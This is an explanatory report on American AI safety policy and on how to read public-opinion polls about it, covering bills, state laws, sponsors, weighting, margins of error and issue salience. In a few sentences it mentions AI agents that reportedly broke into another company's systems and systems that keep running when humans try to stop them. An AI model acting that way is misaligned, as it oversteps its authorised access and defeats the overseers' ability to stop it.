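# Finding Receptive Audiences and Bipartisan Support for AI Safety Policy in the United States

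## What AI safety policy is and what American polls ask about it

AI safety policy is the set of rules meant to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. These rules might require a company to test a system before releasing it, let outsiders audit its precautions, report accidents to the government, or keep the ability to shut the system down. The strictest proposals would ban companies from building some systems. Most of these rules apply only to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so they cover only a few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

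Americans broadly support AI safety policy. Shortly before the November 2026 midterm elections, the Associated Press and NORC, a research center at the University of Chicago, asked adults what the federal government should treat as important in dealing with AI. About 8 in 10, including most people in each party, said keeping AI under human control was "extremely" or "very" important, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Congress has still not passed a general law on AI safety.

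### The main instruments

Legislators first have to decide whom a rule covers. New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, uses computing power instead, covering only developers who train models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Both tests exclude businesses that only use AI.

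Testing before release means checking what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network, before its developer releases it. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary arrangement for the government to examine frontier models before the public gets them. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) connects the order to worries about cyberattacks. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has since proposed the SAFE AI Act, which would put the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, in charge of a process to test and verify models.

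An independent audit examines the company more than the model. It checks whether staff follow the safety procedures that the company has published or that the law requires. Illinois will require an audit every year from 2028, according to *United States*, an overview of the new rules by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. Auditing is harder to legislate than it sounds in a survey question. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a Washington panel at which Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, raised the conflict of interest that arises when a company picks and pays its own auditor. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, said that lawmakers must first define what an AI audit would measure.

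Incident reporting rules require a developer that discovers a serious failure to tell the authorities within a fixed time, so that the authorities can respond and other developers can learn of the danger. From January 2027 New York will give large developers 72 hours; California allows 15 days. The definition of an incident again depends on how the law is written. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, has proposed a list that includes loss of control over autonomous agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own), dangerous cyber capabilities and the failure of critical safeguards, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

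Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, plans to push a shutdown requirement called the AI Kill Switch Act in the new Congress. The bill would make companies maintain the technical ability to turn their AI systems off, and it would give the Secretary of Homeland Security legal authority to order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is an example of a limit on development. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced it in September 2026. It would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without authorization, and to keep running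 when a human tries to stop it. The same month, Trump signed an order requiring federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Poll respondents who hear the word may now think of either the kind of system the bill describes or ordinary AI, such as a chatbot on a government website.

American legislators have so far enacted the milder measures. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois cover transparency, written safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank. Mandatory shutdown powers and bans on development exist only as bills. Someone who tells a pollster that the government should "regulate AI" could mean anything from requiring a yearly report to banning development.

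AI safety policy is also only part of AI policy. Congress and the states are arguing about the electricity and water used by data centers (the warehouses of computers that run AI), about selling advanced chips to China, and about police surveillance. None of those disputes is mainly about whether an AI system is safe, but voters may not separate the issues that way. At the panel Keith covered, Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said that voters increasingly see AI, surveillance and data centers as connected.

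### The risks that pollsters ask about

"Are you worried about AI?" is a question about several different things, and pollsters usually break it up.

Many people worry most about jobs. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was people losing work, including himself, and he described self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate at all hours. Auditing frontier models would not address this concern. The proposals aimed at it mostly involve money and training, such as the fund Warner wants to pay for retraining and tuition.

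Questions about children tend to concern chatbots and schools. Parents and teachers worry about what a chatbot may tell a lonely teenager and what pupils fail to learn when software does their schoolwork. New York's governor signed a law in October 2026 that restricts emotionally manipulative responses to minors and the encouragement of suicide or disordered eating. A legislator can support that law and oppose every rule on frontier models, or the reverse.

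Another group of harms comes from people who use AI for fraud and false information, by imitating a voice, faking a video or producing lies cheaply. Fiefia would leave these harms and children's online safety to the states, and have the federal government deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Many of the current bills fit this division fairly well, though other legislators would draw the line elsewhere.

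Pollsters ask about catastrophic risks from weapons and from loss of human control. The worry about weapons is that someone could use a model to help attack critical computer systems or make a biological or chemical agent. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people who run it and they cannot reliably stop it. Until recently, most people knew of this risk only from films, and Theusch mentioned *The Terminator* when he talked about it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and politicians began to talk about rogue agents. Tam notes that the likelihood and timing of the worst outcomes remain uncertain.

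One person can hold these worries at very different strengths. Theusch was definite about trucks, but on machines escaping control he said he did not know where it would land. A single figure for "concern about AI" would hide that difference, which affects which proposal he might care about.

### US policy in December 2026

The United States has no general federal AI safety law. Several bipartisan bills would create mandatory audits, incident reports or shutdown powers, but Congress has enacted none. On December 1, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive law within a year, while Schruers expected some movement but doubted how comprehensive it would be. Some states have gone further. California's frontier law has been in force since January 2026, those of New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027, and Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers.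 The main federal safety commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement that Trump signed on September 29 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies met administration officials on December 3 and agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to aim for a first review by independent board committees by January 31, according to Channel NewsAsia's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will control the agenda from January, but Trump has promised to veto their legislation, the Associated Press' *Democrats win the US House and Senate* reports.

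### Who runs the polls

News organizations poll to find out what the public currently thinks and, in an election year, whom those views help. The Associated Press and NORC asked whether AI was developing too fast, what the government should put first, how Trump was handling AI, and which party people trusted on it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) mentions that NBC's exit poll asked people who had just voted how heavily AI and data centers had weighed on their choice.

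Gallup and the Pew Research Center, two long-established nonpartisan organizations, are most useful for tracking change over time because they ask the public the same questions repeatedly. For example, Gallup asks whether AI does more harm than good, and The Contrarian's *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI* compares young adults' answers from this year with those from 2024.

University researchers more often want to know why people answer as they do, such as whether people who trust technology companies support regulation less, or whether people who understand AI better fear it less or fear different things. Researchers at Purdue University and elsewhere have gathered about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies from 2014 to 2023 into a database. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, used it to see what earlier researchers had asked. The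 great majority of the questions were about what people know or believe about AI. Far fewer were about what people feel about it or what they do, which is a serious gap for anyone looking for people willing to call a senator.

Advocacy groups poll to learn which proposals people support and which arguments increase that support, and to show favorable results to legislators. A team at the FrameWorks Institute, a nonprofit that studies how the public understands social questions, examines the underlying assumptions people have about AI before they hear any arguments, such as the belief that nobody can stop it.

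Industry groups argue the opposite case, and their poll questions reflect it. CCIA wants one national standard, and Schruers argues that differing state rules fall hardest on small businesses and could drive some services out of a state. A group with that position has good reason to ask whether people still want a rule when the question mentions its cost or competition with China. Such questions are reasonable, as are advocates' questions about catastrophe. But the sponsor chooses which considerations respondents hear, and the wording and the selection of respondents can change the result considerably.

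### Why anyone studies audiences

Advocates study public opinion partly because their money is limited. An organization with a small staff cannot talk to everyone, and it gains little by pursuing people who already agree or never will. It needs to know who is open to a particular proposal and which of those people would act on it. Companies want to know what customers will accept and what kind of regulation is coming. Dreksler and colleagues add that developers can use such research to decide how their systems ought to behave.

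Legislators study audiences to get elected, and some have already built campaigns on what they found. William Lawrence, a Democrat, won a House seat in Michigan after campaigning mainly against local data centers and calling for a pause in AI development. Legislators also need more detail than a campaign does, including how to carry out a policy that voters support. Fiefia thinks public support for mandatory audits is strong in Utah, but he and his colleagues are still looking for a way to require them without expanding the state government.

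Isabelle Freiling, who studies communication at the University of Utah, adds a democratic argument. She told KSL, in *As US pushes to 'win' AI race*, that broad public debate would give AI regulation legitimacy, since the technology affects groups differently and some will lose by it. She compared leaving the rules to technology companies with letting Exxon decide how to regulate oil. Her argument establishes that the public should have a say, but not that a popular rule will work. Some technology leaders object that nobody can write good rules for something so poorly understood without giving up part of its benefits, and a poll cannot settle that objection.

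### Agreement without a law

If most Republicans and most Democrats want the government to keep AI under human control, we would expect Congress to have acted by now. Hostility between the parties does not explain the delay well. In November, House members from both parties founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which already has more than two dozen members, according to Lau and colleagues. The FRONTIER Act began as a joint effort by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

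The polls may overstate the agreement because their questions are easy to say yes to. Or the agreement may be real but weak, so that a voter who wants AI regulated still votes based on prices. People may also agree on the aim but disagree about the means, as happened with the FRONTIER Act. Trahan is rewriting the bill, and one of her changes would let stricter state laws stand alongside the federal one. Obernolte has not signed on. The question of whose rules would prevail was enough to strain their partnership, even though neither had changed their mind about audits or incident reports. Pollsters ask the public about that question much less often than they ask whether AI is frightening.

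## Check what a poll can show

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) opens with the finding that 86% of voters want a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems. The institute, a Washington organization that polls on AI policy, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026. In the same survey, 59% supported government testing of advanced models for national security risks. Both figures are correct, but they measure support for two different proposals, not for AI safety policy in general. Anyone who uses them should find out who paid for the survey, who answered it, what the questions said, whether respondents heard the other side's case, and how many people each subgroup figure is based on.

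### Who paid

A sponsor chooses a poll's questions and decides which results to publicize. The AI Policy Institute wrote its own questionnaire, ran the survey and put the 86% on the cover of its report. TechNet, a network of technology executives that wants a single national AI policy, commissioned a poll in June 2025 and also put the most favorable figure in its headline. Highlighting a favorable result does not make either poll wrong.

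Outsiders can check a poll when its sponsor publishes the questions and detailed results. The AI Policy Institute released the full wording of its questions and its crosstabs, the tables that break down each answer by party, age and other traits. Most of the criticisms of its report below come from those tables. TechNet also published its questionnaire. Napolitan News Service (2025), which publishes polls of registered voters, keeps its crosstabs confidential, so readers can't check its claims about how groups differ.

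### Who answered, and how the pollster found them

In a random sample, the pollster selects people by chance. The Pew Research Center (2025) recruits its panel by picking home addresses at random, which gives nearly every American adult a chance of selection. The firms that conduct the Fox News (2025) poll pick registered voters at random from a national voter file, then call them or text them a link to the survey. People join an opt-in panel by signing up with a company that sends them surveys, usually for small rewards. The AI Policy Institute got its respondents from such panels through a supplier, Cint Exchange.

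This matters more for AI than for most subjects. People who take online surveys for money are probably more comfortable with computers than other Americans of the same age and party, and that may affect how they feel about AI. Researchers can't measure this difference from the survey alone.

Opt-in panels are cheap and common, and academics use them too. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2026) used several suppliers, including Cint, for a national survey of 2,509 people in February 2026. Random samples have a weakness too, because most of the people a pollster selects never answer.

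The AI Policy Institute offers some evidence for its panel. In 2023 it paid YouGov, a larger polling company, to repeat some of its questions word for word, and the results were similar. But YouGov also relies mostly on volunteers, so the test mainly shows that two groups of volunteers gave similar answers.

Polls also differ in the population they survey. The institute polled likely voters, TechNet polled registered voters, and Pew polls all adults. That alone may explain a difference of a few points between their results.

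### Weighting and the margin of error

Pollsters adjust an unrepresentative sample by weighting it, which means counting answers from underrepresented groups more and answers from overrepresented groups less. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), only 55 of the 1,007 respondents were Hispanic, about 5%, but Hispanic respondents make up 11% of the weighted sample. On average, each of those 55 people counted about twice.

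The institute weighted responses by gender, race, education, age and 2024 presidential vote. It also gave less weight to people who failed attention checks, which are questions that catch respondents who click without reading. AP-NORC (2026) instead removes careless respondents. In its May 2026 survey, it dropped 107 interviews with people who skipped at least half the questions, finished in under a third of the usual time, or gave the same answer to every item in each grid of questions.

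Weighting can only correct for traits that the pollster has measured. It can give a sample the right number of older Republicans, but it can't make those who joined an online panel typical of those who didn't. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) also used an opt-in sample, but its weights included internet use, which should help somewhat in a poll about AI.

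Weighting also makes the results less precise. If a few people count double, the results depend more on who those few people happened to be. Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, the factor by which weighting and other features of the survey multiply the variance, compared with a simple random sample of the same size. If a pollster doesn't report the design effect, a reader can usually calculate it from the margin of error.

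For a simple random sample, the 95% margin of error on a result near 50% is

margin = 0.98 ÷ √n

where n is the number of respondents. With 1,007 people this gives 3.1 points. The AI Policy Institute gives its margin as 4.2 points, which is 1.36 times as large. Squaring 1.36 gives a design effect of about 1.85. In other words, the survey is about as precise as a simple random sample of 544 people.

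That is fairly normal. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania reports a design effect of 1.67 and a margin of ±3.48 points for 1,320 adults, and the formula reproduces that margin almost exactly. TechNet's pollster, Morning Consult, reported a margin of ±2 points for 2,065 voters. The simple formula gives that margin with no design effect, even though Morning Consult weighted the sample by region, marital status, home ownership and several other traits. With the AI Policy Institute's design effect, the margin would be about ±3 points. A smaller reported margin may only mean that the pollster left out the design effect.

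The margin of error for an opt-in panel assumes that the volunteers, once weighted, behave like a random sample. If they don't, the real error is larger, and no formula gives its size.

### What the question said

Some respondents will agree with almost any statement a pollster puts to them, perhaps because they are polite or in a hurry, or because they have never considered the matter and the statement sounds sensible. Survey researchers call this acquiescence bias.

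The University of Maryland program surveyed 1,202 adults in 2025. According to RCR Wireless (2025), between 59% and 69% agreed with arguments against regulation, such as the danger of stifling innovation, while between 77% and 84% agreed with arguments for preventing harm in advance. Since 59 and 77 add up to 136, at least 36% of respondents must have agreed with arguments on both sides. A person can consistently think that rules are needed and that they will slow companies down. But someone who published only the first set of figures could make the public look opposed to regulation.

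The AI Policy Institute's three highest results all came from asking people whether they agreed or disagreed with a statement. Of the respondents, 86% agreed that there should be an off switch, 84% that loss of control is a serious risk and Congress should ensure someone addresses it, and 82% that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. None of the statements mentions a drawback. The one about Congress makes two claims, so it is unclear which one respondents were agreeing with. Respondents answered all three after questions that mentioned cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks.

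Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group that favors AI safeguards, found a similar pattern among Republican voters. In its poll, 82% agreed that big technology companies should not police themselves. Offered three approaches to testing, 71% chose testing required by law. On another question, 50% chose a safety review like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses for medicines.

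A forced choice avoids acquiescence because there is no single statement to agree with, but the result depends heavily on the alternative. When the AI Policy Institute offered a choice between a temporary ban on more powerful AI and no regulation at all, 63% chose the ban. When the alternative to nearly the same ban was mandatory safety standards, 21% chose the ban. Those answers are consistent, since a voter who wants standards could reasonably prefer a ban to no regulation. Still, quoting the 63% as support for a ban would be misleading without mentioning the alternative.

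### Whether respondents heard the other side

The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways. Its *AI Toplines* (2026) give the full questions, so readers can check which ones included an argument against the proposal.

| What respondents chose or supported | Format | Argument against it? | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards over no regulation | Forced choice | No | 78% | 8% |
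| Mandatory testing before release | Support/oppose | Yes | 71% | 13% |
| Safety review over a focus on AI opportunity | Forced choice | Yes | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review, as for new drugs, over light-touch oversight | Forced choice | Yes | 68% | 20% |
| Formal safety review | Support/oppose | Yes | 65% | 19% |
| Required review over voluntary review | Forced choice | No | 65% | 22% |
| Government-led over company-led standards | Forced choice | Yes | 62% | 24% |
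| Government testing for national security risks | Support/oppose | Yes | 59% | 23% |

The question with the highest result gives no argument against regulation, although the institute describes its central questions as presenting regulation with the counterargument attached. The option for mandatory standards mentions preventing bioweapons and keeping AI under human control. The option for no regulation explains only that users, not producers, would be responsible for illegal activity. It mentions no benefit, such as faster progress, lower costs or an advantage over China, so respondents would have to recall the case for it themselves.

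Still, the missing argument doesn't explain the whole range. Mandatory testing got 71% support with an argument against it, more than the 65% that required review got without one. The proposals differ in substance as well as wording, so these results can't show how much of the 19-point range comes from each.

The institute attributes the range to split-sample experiments, in which the pollster randomly divides respondents into groups and gives each group a different version of a question. Any difference between the groups' answers must then come from the wording or from chance. But the crosstabs list about 1,007 answers to every item, so everyone seems to have answered every version, and earlier questions may have influenced later answers.

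The institute's main conclusion still holds. Even the lowest of the eight results, 59%, stays above half after subtracting the 4.2-point margin of error, and every version had at least five supporters for every two opponents. About 60% to 80% of these likely voters preferred federal oversight, depending on how the institute asked the question. The web version of the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) acknowledges that the size of the majority depends on the question. The 86% figure is higher because it measures agreement with an attractive idea presented without drawbacks, so it is best treated as a ceiling.

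### How many people are in the subgroup

Claims about bipartisan support rest on subgroups, which are much smaller than the full sample. The institute interviewed 339 Republicans and 362 Democrats. For 339 people, the simple formula gives a margin of error of ±5.3 points, which rises to about ±7 when multiplied by 1.36 for the design effect. For the 55 Hispanic respondents, the margin is about ±18 points, so their results are nearly useless.

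Comparing two groups adds the uncertainty of both. On the off switch, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans agreed. Margins shrink as results approach 100%, so these figures have margins of about 4.5 and 5.4 points. To get the margin on the gap, square both numbers, add them and take the square root:

√(4.5² + 5.4²) ≈ 7

The gap is therefore 5 ± 7 points, so Republicans might be anywhere from 2 points ahead of Democrats to 12 points behind. The survey doesn't establish whether the parties differ or agree on this question. The institute would have needed about 700 people from each party, roughly twice as many as it had, to reduce the margin to ±5 points.

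The institute nevertheless calls partisan differences "negligible" and says the widest gap in the study is 11 points, on export controls. Its crosstabs contain five wider gaps. The largest is 17 points, with a margin of error of about ±10 points, on the choice between a temporary ban and no regulation. The others are 14 and 15 points on two questions about local data centers, and 12 points on each of two questions about safety review.

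One of those 12-point gaps appeared in a USA Today story, which the Miami Herald ran as *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* It reported that 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans supported a formal review process. But the institute's report puts support for what sounds like the same proposal at 64% among Democrats and 66% among Republicans. Both pairs of numbers are in the crosstabs.

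The institute asked about formal review twice, and the newspaper and the report's chapter on party differences used different questions. The newspaper used the forced choice, which compared formal review to the approval of new drugs and offered letting companies mostly test themselves as the alternative. The chapter used the support/oppose question, which began by mentioning that some White House officials were considering an executive order. Republican support barely differed between the two, but Democratic support was 12 points lower when the question mentioned the White House. Democrats may have been reacting to President Trump, but the questions differ in too many ways to be certain. The gap between the parties in the newspaper's version is 12 ± 9 points. That difference is probably real, although among about two dozen policy questions, chance alone could easily produce one gap that only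 looks real.

Other polls show that wording can change the gap between the parties or even reverse it. Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026) reports that 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats favored regulating AI. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether the government had done too little to regulate AI, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said yes. That question invites people to judge the current government as well as AI. The AI Policy Institute found the parties 6 points apart on working with other countries. When Fox News (2026) asked voters to choose between coordinating with other countries and acting independently, 6 in 10 Democrats chose coordination and 6 in 10 Republicans chose independence.

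Some pollsters make this easier by printing margins of error for each party. AP-NORC (2026) reported ±2.8 points for all 3,040 adults in its June 2026 poll and ±4.6 for the 878 Republicans. State and district polls need particular care, even though legislators prefer them. The Maryland program surveyed 500 people in Iowa's first congressional district. If 200 of them belonged to one party, the margin for that party would be about ±7 points before accounting for weighting.

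### The technology industry's poll

The same checks apply to TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025), which supports a different political position. Morning Consult surveyed 2,065 registered voters online on June 3 and 4, 2025. After seven questions about politics and AI in general, it asked them whether they agreed or disagreed that a single national standard was important so that America could set standards for the rest of the world. It then asked whether they preferred a single national policy on AI development or 50 states mandating their own. There was no "don't know" option, and 71% chose the national policy.

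Nine more items followed. One told respondents that states had considered more than 1,000 AI bills that year and asked whether this "fragmented system" would make it harder to beat China. Five of the six agree/disagree statements favored national standards or criticized state control. Only one item mentioned an argument for letting states lead, and it then asked how concerned people were that conflicting state laws would hurt startups. Morning Consult then repeated the original choice, introducing it with "After learning more". This time 76% chose the national policy, and TechNet (2025) used that number in its headline.

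In TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), support rose from 71% to 75% over the course of the survey, and the headline of the November press release (TechNet, 2025) again used the later figure.

The June press release also overstated one result. TechNet reported that 69% believe state and local governments do not have the knowledge to identify security vulnerabilities, but respondents had only agreed that those authorities "may not have" it.

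The one-sided material shown between the two times the question was asked raised support by only four or five points, though. Support was already high the first time, when respondents had read just one statement in favor of a national standard. The options offered probably explain much of that support. Fifty separate policies sound chaotic, while a "single national development policy" could contain almost anything. Voters could choose it whether they want Congress to ban superintelligence or leave companies alone.

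The AI Policy Institute's poll on the same subject may have found much the same opinion as TechNet's, which each sponsor then described in the way that suited it. Only 16% of the institute's respondents said that states should not be allowed to regulate AI, but 50% chose a middle option, that states should be allowed to regulate until Congress passes federal legislation. Another 20% would let states set their own rules. The institute adds the 50% to the 20% and reports that 70% want states to keep some authority. It could equally add the 50% to the 16% and report that 66% would accept federal rules in place of state rules once Congress acts, which is close to TechNet's 71%.

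### Opinions that people barely hold

Many respondents have never thought about how the government should oversee frontier models until a survey asks them. Most answer anyway.

The Searchlight Institute, a Washington think tank, asked Americans what an AI tool is doing when it responds to a question. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) reports that 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a human writes each answer. Only 28% chose the correct description, that the tool guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. Regular users did no better, at 27%. The four shares add up to 100%, so respondents apparently had no way to say they didn't know, and some of the 45% were probably guessing.

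People can have a real opinion about a technology without understanding it. Most people who want meat inspected couldn't explain how bacteria spread, and a general wish for independent checks on powerful AI systems may be just as genuine. Opinions about the details of those checks depend more on understanding how AI works. Someone who thinks an AI system is a database would expect a company to fix a dangerous answer by deleting an entry, and so has little reason to wonder how well testing can find dangerous behavior in advance or what an auditor would look at.

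One sign of weak opinions is that many people say they aren't sure when a poll gives them that option. When Napolitan News Service asked in July 2025 whether AI poses a serious threat to national security, 41% said yes, 23% said no and 36% weren't sure. On the AI Policy Institute's eight oversight questions, between 12% and 18% weren't sure. TechNet's main question didn't offer that option, so everyone who answered had to pick a side.

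A better test is to ask the same people again some months later and see how many change their answers, because a stable national percentage can hide many people switching in both directions. Annenberg's panel is suitable for this, since 1,241 of the people it interviewed in June and July 2026 had also taken part in February and March.

Weak opinions can change quickly once a campaign or a trusted politician gives people a reason. In Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026), Shaw, the Republican partner in the poll, said that attitudes about AI regulation "remain fluid". An advocate who finds 70% support for a rule that nobody has yet campaigned against should expect to lose some of that support.

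### A short checklist

- **Sponsor:** Find out who paid, and get the full questionnaire. If there is only a press release, don't build an argument on the number.
- **Sample:** Note whether the pollster surveyed adults, registered voters or likely voters, and whether it chose them at random or used volunteers.
- **Wording:** Read the whole question, including the option that lost. Treat agreement with a statement that mentions no cost as a ceiling.
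- **Other side:** Check whether respondents heard a real argument against the proposal. If the pollster asked the same thing twice, use the answer from before the persuasion.
- **Other versions:** Look for differently worded questions on the same subject, and quote the range.
- **Subgroups:** Divide 0.98 by the square root of the group's size, then multiply by the square root of the design effect. If a gap is smaller than its own margin, don't report it as a difference or as proof of agreement.
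- **Strength:** See how many people weren't sure, and whether they were free to say so.

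## Separate worry from political priority

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll at the start of October 2026, 62% of registered voters said AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind, and 84% saw it as a threat to American workers, according to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. A few days later, AP-NORC asked adults which issues were among the most important in their vote. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that only 35% named AI, compared with 85% for the economy, 84% for the cost of living, 69% for health care and 64% for the war with Iran.

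The Reuters/Ipsos poll measured worry, while AP-NORC measured salience, which is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. An issue can rank high on one measure and low on the other. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, more voters saw AI as a threat to American workers than said the same of foreign competition (74%), large corporations (73%) or illegal immigration (60%). But when voters picked their most important issue in the November exit poll, immigration came second to the economy among people backing Republicans (CBS News, 2026). AI was not near the top for supporters of either party.

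The Reuters/Ipsos poll also found that 57% of voters, including a third of Republicans, thought the Trump administration was not taking AI's risks seriously enough or at all, and 54% thought the same of Congress. Among Democrats, 80% supported stricter government regulation, as did 61% of Republicans.

### Why a popular view can have little effect

Suppose 100 people vote in a district, and 80 want mandatory audits of frontier models while 20 oppose them. If one in 40 supporters would choose a candidate on that issue alone, a legislator who backs audits gains 2 votes. If one in 4 opponents would, perhaps because they work for companies that would bear the cost, the legislator loses 5, for a net loss of 3 despite 80% support. The numbers are invented, but on any issue, the number of votes each side can move is the number of people who hold that view multiplied by the share who would change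 their vote over it.

Even voters who care a great deal about AI have little reason to switch parties over it unless they prefer the other party's candidate on the issue. In July 2026, 51% of adults told the Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party on AI policy. In March, according to Newsmax's *Poll* (2026), NBC found that 20% of registered voters thought Republicans were better at handling AI and 19% chose Democrats, while most of the rest said neither party was doing a good job or that both were about the same.

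Legislators also act on what they believe voters care about, and they may be wrong. In Punchbowl News' April survey, *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), senior congressional staff chose the three issues they expected to matter most to Americans in the midterms. Inflation and the cost of living were chosen by 93% of staff, while AI and data centers were chosen by 6%, with almost no difference between Democrats and Republicans. If an advocate had shown these staff a poll with 80% support for audits, most would probably have doubted that many of those supporters would vote on the issue.

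Low salience doesn't make an unpopular position safe, though. Alex Jacquez of the Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, told NDTV Profit after the election that members of Congress would fear opposing voters on AI more than the industry's campaign money. A legislator can reasonably worry that an opponent will run an ad on the issue next time, when more people care. Governors Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania grew more skeptical of data centers as the election approached. Andrew Mamo, who advises Democratic candidates, took this as a sign of public resistance but said he hadn't seen the governors' internal polls.

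### Ways to measure salience

Gallup (2026) asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Respondents answer in their own words, and Gallup sorts the answers into categories. Other pollsters supply a list, as the Republican firm Cygnal did after the midterms. Its founder, Brent Buchanan, described the result at a webinar covered in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). AP-NORC's October question let people name several issues. Exit pollsters asked voters how large a factor an issue had been in their vote, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports the answers for AI data centers.

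| What respondents answered | AI's result | For comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important problem, in their own words (July) | Under 0.5% | Government or poor leadership, 28% | Gallup |
| What drove their vote, from a list (November) | 1% | Lowest option on the list | Mills |
| Most important issues in their vote, several allowed (October) | 35% | Economy, 85% | EconoTimes |
| A major factor in their vote (November) | Over half, for AI data centers | Cost of living, about 90% | CBS News |

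The share of voters who identified AI as an important issue in 2026 ranged from almost none to more than half, depending on the question. Most of that spread comes from how much each question made issues compete. On an open-ended question, voters had to think of AI before the country's other problems. On a "major factor" question, they could call ten issues major factors and vote on only one of them. In the same exit poll, roughly nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor, so "over half" is a fairly low score for AI.

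Gallup's figure probably undercounts AI-related answers. Its nearest category, "Advancement of computers/technology", stayed under 0.5% in every month from January to July except April, when it reached 1%. Gallup could count someone who says "I'm going to lose my job to a machine" under unemployment, and someone angry about a data center's effect on the power bill under the cost of living. Few such answers can be in the unemployment category, though, since all of it came to only 1% in July. Pew Research Center (2026) got a similar result that month when it asked registered voters to name the one issue they most wanted their local candidates for Congress to talk about. Economic issues came to 29%, and AI wasn't among the answers that reached 4%.

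A poll's list of issues can also leave AI out. In February, Rasmussen Reports' *Questions* (2026) asked likely voters to choose their most important midterm issue from the economy, immigration, national security, health care, education, energy policy, taxes and climate change. A voter who cared only about AI had to pick one of those.

News coverage can make an issue familiar without making people vote on it, though pollsters sometimes treat attention as a measure of political priority. Narrative Strategies (2026) surveyed 1,033 registered voters in June and found that 48% had recently seen, read or heard "a lot" about AI, compared with 36% for health care costs and access. In an AP-NORC poll four months later, about twice as many people counted health care among their most important issues as counted AI.

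An open-ended question or a ranking is a better guide to whether an issue will change votes, because voters also have to rank issues when they choose between candidates. But someone who ranks AI first may already support the candidate who agrees with them. To test whether the issue changes votes, a pollster can describe two candidates, randomly vary their positions on AI and prices, and see which differences make respondents switch candidates.

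### The November 2026 exit polls

NDTV Profit reported that two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI will harm society more than it will help. CBS News also found that most voters think AI does more harm than good, and that AI data centers were a major factor for over half.

The NBC and CBS findings are probably not independent. In 2025, every national news network and the Associated Press used the same poll, run by the research firm SSRS (2025). Asianet Newsable's *Voters Send Sharp Warning As Economic Anxiety Shapes Outcomes* (2026) reports that SSRS again conducted the exit polls in 2026 for a group of media organizations. If NBC and CBS reported answers from the same interviews, one result does not confirm the other.

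Another weakness of the "major factor" item is that it combines AI and data centers. A voter thinking about noise from a building site could give the same answer as one thinking about rogue agents, so advocates of frontier AI rules can't count both as supporters.

But when voters had to choose a top issue, the economy came first in the exit poll and the state of democracy second. The AP Voter Poll, a survey of about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, also found that most voters considered one of those two the country's top issue, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026). Cygnal's 1% is consistent with both polls.

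Cygnal also asked which industries Democrats should crack down on now that they had won. Respondents placed AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and pharmaceutical companies. Voters seem willing to support a crackdown, but few had chosen a candidate to get one, so a legislator who did nothing about AI might not lose votes.

### Did the summer's hacking incidents change opinion?

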